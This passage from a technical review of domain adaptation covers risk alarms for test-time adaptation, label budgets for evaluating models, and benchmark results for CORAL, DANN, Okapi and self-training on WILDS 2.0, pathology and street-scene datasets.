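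*Proxy risk*, one of the validators that Musgrave and colleagues describe, trains a second model with DANN and rewards it for predicting different target labels from the model being checked. If the two models' predictions often differ and the second model still fits the source and matches the features, the data do not determine the labels. With swapped classes, this could reveal the ambiguity, but not which model is right. The 2022 ranking left out proxy risk because it requires a full training run for every model it checks.

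### An alarm for streams

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alarm for models that adapt during use, with a limit on false alarms. The alarm should sound when the average error since the start of the stream exceeds the source error by more than a tolerance, such as five points.

1. Before deployment, measure the model's error on labelled source data, and compute an upper limit for it that allows for sampling error.
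2. Flag an example as a likely mistake if the model's uncertainty, one minus its highest predicted probability, exceeds a threshold. Choose the threshold that best separates right from wrong predictions on 1,000 labelled source examples.
3. After each adaptation step, choose the threshold again on the same source examples, because methods like Tent reduce uncertainty.
4. Take the share of flagged examples in the stream so far and subtract the share of source examples that the original model flagged but classified correctly. Subtract a further margin for sampling error that is valid at every point in the stream.
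5. Sound the alarm if the result exceeds the limit from step 1 plus the tolerance.

Suppose the model flags 12% of source examples, and 5% of all source examples are flagged even though the model's prediction is correct. If it flags 40% of the stream, the estimated error is at least 40% − 5% = 35%, before allowing for sampling error.

The estimate is valid if correct predictions flagged in the stream are no more common than correct predictions flagged in the source plus mistakes missed in the stream. For the error rate, this condition is equivalent to the estimate being a lower bound, so it can't be checked without target labels. A shift that lowered the model's confidence but left its predictions correct could trigger a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues checked the condition using target labels and found that it held in nearly all their tests once the stream was under way. The exception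 was an unadapted network on severely corrupted images.

They capped the chance of a false alarm at 20% over the whole stream. The alarm stayed silent on unshifted ImageNet images and on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. On ImageNet images with severe noise, it sounded within 25 steps for each of the four adaptation methods. An earlier label-free monitor, designed by Amoukou and others for models that don't change, gave a very loose bound on classification error in the same kind of test. Another monitor, by Bar and others, detects entropy changes that may be harmless.

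Schirmer and colleagues also made Tent collapse by setting a very high learning rate. The alarm went off soon afterwards, even though a collapsed network can be very confident. This is probably because of step 3, where the collapsed network also gets most of the labelled source examples wrong, so the best threshold flags nearly everything. The method therefore needs labelled source data while the model is in use, which many test-time methods are meant to avoid.

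There is no similar limit on missed alarms, and detection can be slow because the alarm tracks an average over the whole stream. Suppose the error stays at its source level of 10% for 900 batches, then jumps to 50%. Even with target labels and no sampling error, the average would take another 159 batches to pass 16% (15% plus a one-point allowance in the source limit). Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that such delays may be too long where late detection has serious consequences.

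The alarm also doesn't compare the adapted model with the source-only model. An adapted model can exceed the permitted error and still be much better than the source-only model. The alarm is therefore a reason to collect labels or retrain, but not by itself a reason to switch adaptation off.

### How many labels a check needs

A random sample of labelled target examples avoids all these assumptions. If a model is right on a share $p$ of $n$ such examples, the 95% margin of error is about

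$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 400 labels, the margin is largest when $p$ is 50%, at 4.9 percentage points, and falls to 2.9 points when $p$ is 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

Comparing two models requires a different calculation. Suppose the source-only model is right on 70% of the target and the adapted model on 73%. Only examples on which exactly one of them is right affect the difference. If the adapted model alone is right on a share $b$ and the source-only model alone on a share $c$, the margin for the difference is

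$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose $b$ is 9%, $c$ is 6%, and the models give different wrong answers on another 5% of examples.

| How the labels are used | 95% margin for the 3-point difference |
|---|---|
| A separate random sample of 400 for each model | 6.3 points |
| One random sample of 400 for both models | 3.8 points |
| 400 random examples on which the models disagree | 1.7 points |

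One random sample of 400 labelled examples would not show which model is better. An 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 1,300 random labels. About 250 are enough if they are spent only on examples where the two models disagree, which can be found without labels. This assumes that there are enough unlabelled examples to measure the rate of disagreement accurately. Labelling only the disagreements gives the difference in accuracy between the models, but not the accuracy of either.

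Musgrave and colleagues argue that any labelled target data should go into training, since some labelled data are better than none. That may well produce a better model, but labels used to train or select a model can't give an unbiased measure of its performance. If 20 models all had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent mistakes, the top score on a sample of 400 would be about 74%. Adapted models usually share many mistakes, which reduces this bias, but a fair final check still needs labelled examples that weren't used for training or selection.

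Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a model that calls everyone healthy is right 95% of the time. A random sample of 400 patients would contain about 20 with pneumonia, so the margin of error for the share of ill patients detected could be as large as 22 percentage points. Labelling more of the patients whom either model considers ill gives more precise figures, provided the calculation corrects for how often each kind of patient was sampled. In a stream, the result applies only to the period the sample covers, so a new scanner or season requires new labels.

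## Deciding whether to adapt: results on shifts from real applications

Researchers have mostly tested adaptation on shifts that few hospitals or conservation agencies face, such as from photographs to sketches or from one set of digits to another. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) therefore built a test from data that an organisation could realistically collect. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets from WILDS, an earlier benchmark of labelled data, making each dataset 3 to 13 times as large. The tasks include finding tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, estimating wealth from satellite images of new countries and predicting the biological activity of molecules with new structures.

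Each dataset has labelled source domains for training, other labelled domains for choosing settings, and target domains whose labels are used only for the final score. Camelyon17, the tissue slide dataset, uses three hospitals for training, a fourth for choosing settings and a fifth for the final score. Sagawa and colleagues tried ten random settings per method on each dataset, chose the one that did best on the separate labelled domain, and repeated the training with it 3 to 10 times. They ran more than 600 experiments. This procedure avoids choosing settings with target labels, which Musgrave and colleagues found in most published code, but it requires an additional labelled domain, which many users don't have.

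### CORAL and DANN on six datasets

CORAL and DANN could run on six of the eight datasets. The version of CORAL used here matches the features' means as well as their covariances, and DANN trains the features against a discriminator. The table gives performance on the target, with the standard deviation across repeated runs.

| Task (measure) | Source-only | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital (accuracy, %) | 82.0 ± 7.4 | 77.9 ± 6.6 | 68.4 ± 9.2 |
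| Land use, later years (accuracy in the worst region, %) | 34.8 ± 1.5 | 34.1 ± 0.6 | 34.6 ± 1.7 |
| Wealth, new countries (correlation, worse of urban and rural) | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.36 ± 0.08 | 0.33 ± 0.10 |
| Molecules, new structures (average precision, %) | 28.3 ± 0.1 | 26.6 ± 0.2 | 20.4 ± 0.8 |
| Animals, new cameras (macro-F1, %) | 32.2 ± 1.2 | 27.9 ± 0.4 | 31.9 ± 1.4 |
| Star ratings, new reviewers (accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, %) | 54.2 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 | 53.3 ± 0.0 |

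Neither CORAL nor DANN beat the source-only model on any of the six datasets. The losses on molecules are clear, but some of the other differences are too small to matter, such as DANN's on land use and animals. The hospital results vary so much from run to run that even ten runs per method, the most for any dataset, would leave a standard error of about 3 points on the 4.1-point gap between CORAL and the source-only model. DANN's gap of 13.6 points is harder to attribute to chance, but all the hospital figures come from a single target hospital.

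On the wealth task, both methods also did worse than the source-only model on new images from the *source* countries. The source-only model's correlation there was 0.66, compared with 0.54 for CORAL and 0.50 for DANN. The gap between source and target performance was 0.17 or 0.18 for all three models, so matching did not narrow it. Instead, matching made the features less informative for both groups of countries. If one group is richer, perfect matching also forces errors, just as it does when class proportions differ.

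The unlabelled images contained useful information that the methods failed to extract. Sagawa and colleagues had the true labels of these images for two of the tasks. When they trained on those labels as well, the target score rose from 34.8% to 58.7% for land use and from 32.2% to 44.0% for animals.

### The same code on photographs and sketches

A fault in the code could also explain poor results, so Sagawa and colleagues ran the same methods on DomainNet, adapting from photographs to sketches. DANN raised accuracy from 35.9% to 39.4%, close to the 40.0% that other researchers had reported. CORAL lowered accuracy from 35.9% to 33.6%, and Sagawa and colleagues found no published CORAL result for this pair of domains. The check therefore supports their DANN code more than their CORAL code.

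Some of the contrast between the two tests may come from how Sagawa and colleagues chose the settings, rather than from the type of shift. On DomainNet, they followed common practice and used target labels. In the 2022 tests by Musgrave and colleagues, choosing DANN's settings without target labels lowered its score by about five points, more than the 3.5 points DANN gained on the sketches.

The search range for $\lambda$, the weight on the matching term, also mattered. It ran from 0.1 to 10, so the search couldn't select a model trained without matching, even if that was the best choice. This makes the test a fair measure of matching itself, but a practitioner who includes the source-only model among the candidates can avoid some of the losses.

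Batch normalisation is another possible cause. During training with CORAL, DANN and two self-training methods (FixMatch and a simpler one called Pseudo-Label), labelled and unlabelled images shared batch statistics. As the example with two scanners showed, statistics from a mixture may suit neither part of it. All four methods did worse than the source-only model on the hospital slides, while Noisy Student and a pre-training method called SwAV, which normalise the two kinds of image separately, did better. But FixMatch reached 50.2% on the sketches, the best result there, so shared statistics can't always be harmful. Sagawa and colleagues suggest instead that FixMatch failed on the slides because it updates its predicted labels with every batch and so learns from poor labels early in training.

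### Two replies

CORAL and DANN date from 2015 and 2016, and Sagawa and colleagues concede that newer matching methods can do better. They also note that both methods treat all source domains as one distribution and all target domains as another. A method that used the differences between individual domains, such as cameras, might do better.

This objection limits what the results show about feature matching in general, but the earlier evidence gives little reason to expect newer methods to reverse them. CDAN is newer than DANN but did only about as well, both in RLSbench and when Musgrave and colleagues tuned the two equally.

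Bartlett, Romiti and colleagues (2022) responded with *Okapi*, a new method tested on the same benchmark. Okapi also brings source and target features closer together, but one example at a time. For each image, it finds the images from other domains with the most similar features, then trains the network to make their features more alike. It skips images whose domain a classifier can identify too confidently, since they probably have no good counterpart in other domains. DANN's feature matching does not exclude such images.

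The next table compares Okapi with the source-only model and FixMatch on the three datasets Bartlett and colleagues tested. In the comments task, the model detects toxic comments and is scored by its accuracy on the demographic group where it does worst.

| Task | Source-only, original | Source-only, repeated | FixMatch, repeated | Okapi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (macro-F1, %) | 32.2 | 33.3 ± 0.3 | 35.2 ± 0.7 | 36.1 ± 0.9 |
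| Wealth (correlation) | 0.49 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 0.34 ± 0.12 | 0.55 ± 0.10 |
| Comments (accuracy, %) | 66.6 | 68.5 ± 2.2 | not tested | 69.7 ± 2.0 |

Okapi's gain over the repeated source-only model is convincing only for animals. On comments, the gain is 1.2 points, which is about as large as its standard error over five runs. On wealth, the gain is 0.02, while the scores vary by 0.10 across the five ways of dividing up the countries.

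For the two image datasets, Bartlett and colleagues also replaced the original networks with a newer one, ConvNeXt. On animals, FixMatch did worse than the source-only model with the original network, but 1.9 points better than it with ConvNeXt. Whether unlabelled data help can therefore depend on the network. CORAL and DANN might also do better with ConvNeXt, but Bartlett and colleagues did not test them, and their three datasets don't include the hospital slides.

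### When the target lacks some of the inputs

Records from different organisations often contain different fields, a problem that is rare with images. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *MASH-Bench*, study this problem with 6,968 records of mass shootings from four American databases. They train on three databases and test on the fourth, predicting an incident's severity, in terms of the number of victims, from facts such as the kind of place and the attacker's age. The largest database, the Gun Violence Archive, lists five fields, including place, age and gender, as "unknown" for every incident.

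When the archive was the target, the source-only model, CORAL and importance weighting found none of the incidents in the most severe class, while DANN found 28% on average (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%). On the other three databases, CORAL lowered the share found by 49 to 68 percentage points and importance weighting by 33 to 42. Sharma and Sharma conclude that DANN retains some signal where the other two methods depend on target features that contain too little information.

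The signal is very weak, though. Of the archive's 6,162 incidents, only 11 are in the most severe class under one definition and 2 under the other. About one in 530 of DANN's warnings was correct. Random picks would be correct one time in 560 under the first definition and about one in 3,100 under the second. Where DANN found many of the severe incidents, it flagged most of the archive. The confidence interval covers variation between training configurations but doesn't account for the uncertainty from having so few severe incidents.

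A second experiment by Sharma and Sharma shows the cause more clearly. They replaced the same five fields with "unknown" in all four databases and retrained the source-only model. On each of the three smaller databases, the share of severe incidents it found fell to zero, from between 54% and 80%. On the archive, the share rose to 75%, but only because the model now flagged almost everything as severe. Even when they gave the original model the archive's true class proportions, it still found no severe incidents. Missing fields were therefore a major cause of the failure, and neither matching nor reweighting can supply information that the target doesn't contain. Checking which inputs the target has takes a few minutes and should come before choosing a method.

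### Starting from large pre-trained models

Most of the networks in WILDS 2.0 were small by current standards. A network pre-trained on a very large and varied set of images may already give similar features to a street in a computer game and a real one, so adaptation may help it less. In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) tested this with DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision transformer. The task was to label every pixel of a street scene as road, pedestrian and so on. The target was Cityscapes, a set of real street scenes, and the score was the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over classes.

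| Labelled source data | Source-only | Adapted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synthetic set (GTA5) | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 |
| Three synthetic sets, with SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | +4.9 |
| Three synthetic sets, with UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 |
| One real set | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 |
| Three real sets | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

Training on all the Cityscapes labels gives a score of about 85. Adaptation added less as the labelled source data became more varied, and it added nothing when the source data came from three real datasets. Englert and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between runs, so a difference of 0.3 could easily be noise.

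Adaptation made the result depend less on the choice of source data. Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the source-only model's score by 3.8 points and the adapted model's by only 0.7. This is useful to someone who can't tell in advance which synthetic data resemble the target. Adding more unlabelled Cityscapes images to the GTA5 experiment made little difference, changing the score from 79.8 to 79.5.

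The adaptation method in these tests is a form of self-training, with a slowly changing teacher and a penalty that keeps the features close to those of the pre-trained network, so the results don't directly show what CORAL or DANN would add to DINOv2. But they suggest that any method has little room for improvement once the source data are varied enough.

In pathology, large pre-trained models still leave room for improvement because their features differ between hospitals, a claim that *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) makes in its title. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) claims that lightweight adversarial training removes the hospital's influence while preserving accuracy in classifying disease. Preserving accuracy is weaker than improving it at a new hospital, which is what users of adaptation want.

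In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested ComBat, a correction similar to recomputed statistics. ComBat estimates an offset and a scale for each hospital in the features of a pre-trained network, then removes both while trying to keep biological differences. They applied it to six pathology models, four datasets and two ways of combining the features of a slide's patches. ComBat lowered the score in 34 of the 48 combinations, and the average change over all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points. It raised the score in nine of the twelve combinations on CAMELYON16, a set of lymph-node slides, but lowered it in eleven of the twelve on a set of breast cancer slides.

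Lee and colleagues studied a different problem, which may be why their results seem to conflict with these. They moved a classifier to a hospital it had not seen, and raised the average score of two large pathology models by matching the means and standard deviations of the models' features. Carretero and colleagues trained and tested on slides from the same two hospitals. They varied the association between hospital and diagnosis in the training data, from none to the strongest possible, and averaged the score over all levels.

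If nearly all the malignant slides come from one hospital, the average difference between the hospitals is largely the difference between malignant and benign tissue, so removing it also removes the signal that separates the two classes. Recomputed batch statistics fail in the same way when class proportions change. Because the score is an average, it doesn't show whether ComBat would have helped when the association between hospital and malignancy was weak.

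Correcting means and scales can still help a large pre-trained model at a new hospital if the mix of patients is similar. In a vision transformer, which has no batch-normalisation statistics, the correction has to act on the output features. There is less evidence on matching features during training with large models, and it gives no reason to make matching the default.

### An order of decisions

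The source-only model is worth improving first, because it is the baseline every other method has to beat. More varied labelled data can help as much as adaptation. When Englert and colleagues added two synthetic sets to GTA5, the source-only score rose by 7.9 points, almost exactly what adaptation gained when GTA5 was the only source. A better network can also help. When Bartlett and colleagues repeated the source-only model on the wealth task with a newer network, it scored 0.04 above the original, twice what Okapi then added.

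Augmentation comes next, because it needs no target data and little extra computation. Sagawa and colleagues randomly changed properties such as the contrast, colour and rotation of each training image and blanked out a patch of it. For the wealth task, whose satellite images have seven channels, they used a similar but smaller set of changes. The table compares augmentation alone with two methods that combine it with the unlabelled images.

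| Task | Source-only, no augmentation | Source-only, augmentation | SwAV pre-training | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | 70.8 | 82.0 | 91.4 | 86.7 |
| Land use | 33.7 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 37.8 |
| Animals | 30.6 | 32.2 | 29.0 | 32.1 |
| Wealth | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Augmentation helped most on the hospital slides, probably because random colour changes imitate the differences in staining between hospitals. A practitioner who knows how the target will differ can choose augmentations to match, as long as they leave the label unchanged. Cropping a photograph of a field can remove some of the wheat heads that a detector has to find, and molecules have few well-established augmentations, so Sagawa and colleagues used no augmentation on those two tasks.

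The third decision is whether to pre-train on unlabelled images from the application. One pre-training method, SwAV, sorts images into clusters and trains the network to put altered copies of the same image in the same cluster. Sagawa and colleagues ran it on the unlabelled images, then trained the network on the labelled source data. On the hospital slides, this raised accuracy to 91.4% and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 to 2.0 points. Without SwAV, the network for this task started from random weights, so some of the gain may come from pre-training in general rather than from using the application's images. A user who starts from a large pathology model will probably gain less.

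SwAV added only 1.5 points on land use, where the network already had weights from ImageNet. It lowered the scores for wealth and for animals, where the unlabelled images came from cameras other than the target ones. It took about three days per dataset on four graphics processors, while the other image methods took less than a day on one processor.

Pre-training on an application's own text didn't help either. Sagawa and colleagues continued to train a language model on unlabelled comments and reviews. Its target scores were slightly lower than without this step, but the difference was smaller than the spread between runs. They suggest that the model's original training text already resembled the comments and reviews.

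Adaptation is the last step, and the method should depend on what has changed. If the measuring conditions differ but the mix of classes doesn't, recomputing the statistics takes the least compute and is easy to undo. On the Camelyon17 slides, Eastwood and colleagues reached 84.0% accuracy this way, close to the 82.0% achieved with augmentation alone in WILDS 2.0. The two studies used different networks and hospitals, so comparing them doesn't show whether recomputing would still help after augmentation. If mainly the class proportions have changed, the appropriate method is to reweight the predictions.

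Among methods that retrain the network, Noisy Student is better supported than CORAL or DANN for shifts like those in WILDS 2.0. It improved results on the tumour and land-use tasks, but it can also hurt performance, as it did on the wealth task. Feature matching is best supported when source and target look very different, as photographs and sketches do, but have similar class proportions. Comparing the adapted model with the source-only model on labelled target examples can show which one to keep.

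Labelling a few more target examples for training may also help more than adaptation. Englert and colleagues added 186 labelled Cityscapes images, a sixteenth of the usual training set, to the training data of a model trained on three synthetic sets. This raised its score from 79.7 to 83.0 without adaptation, while adaptation without the labels raised it to 81.5. Using both gave 85.1, the same as training on all the Cityscapes labels. For the model trained on three real sets, the 186 images added only half a point on their own and 1.7 points with adaptation.
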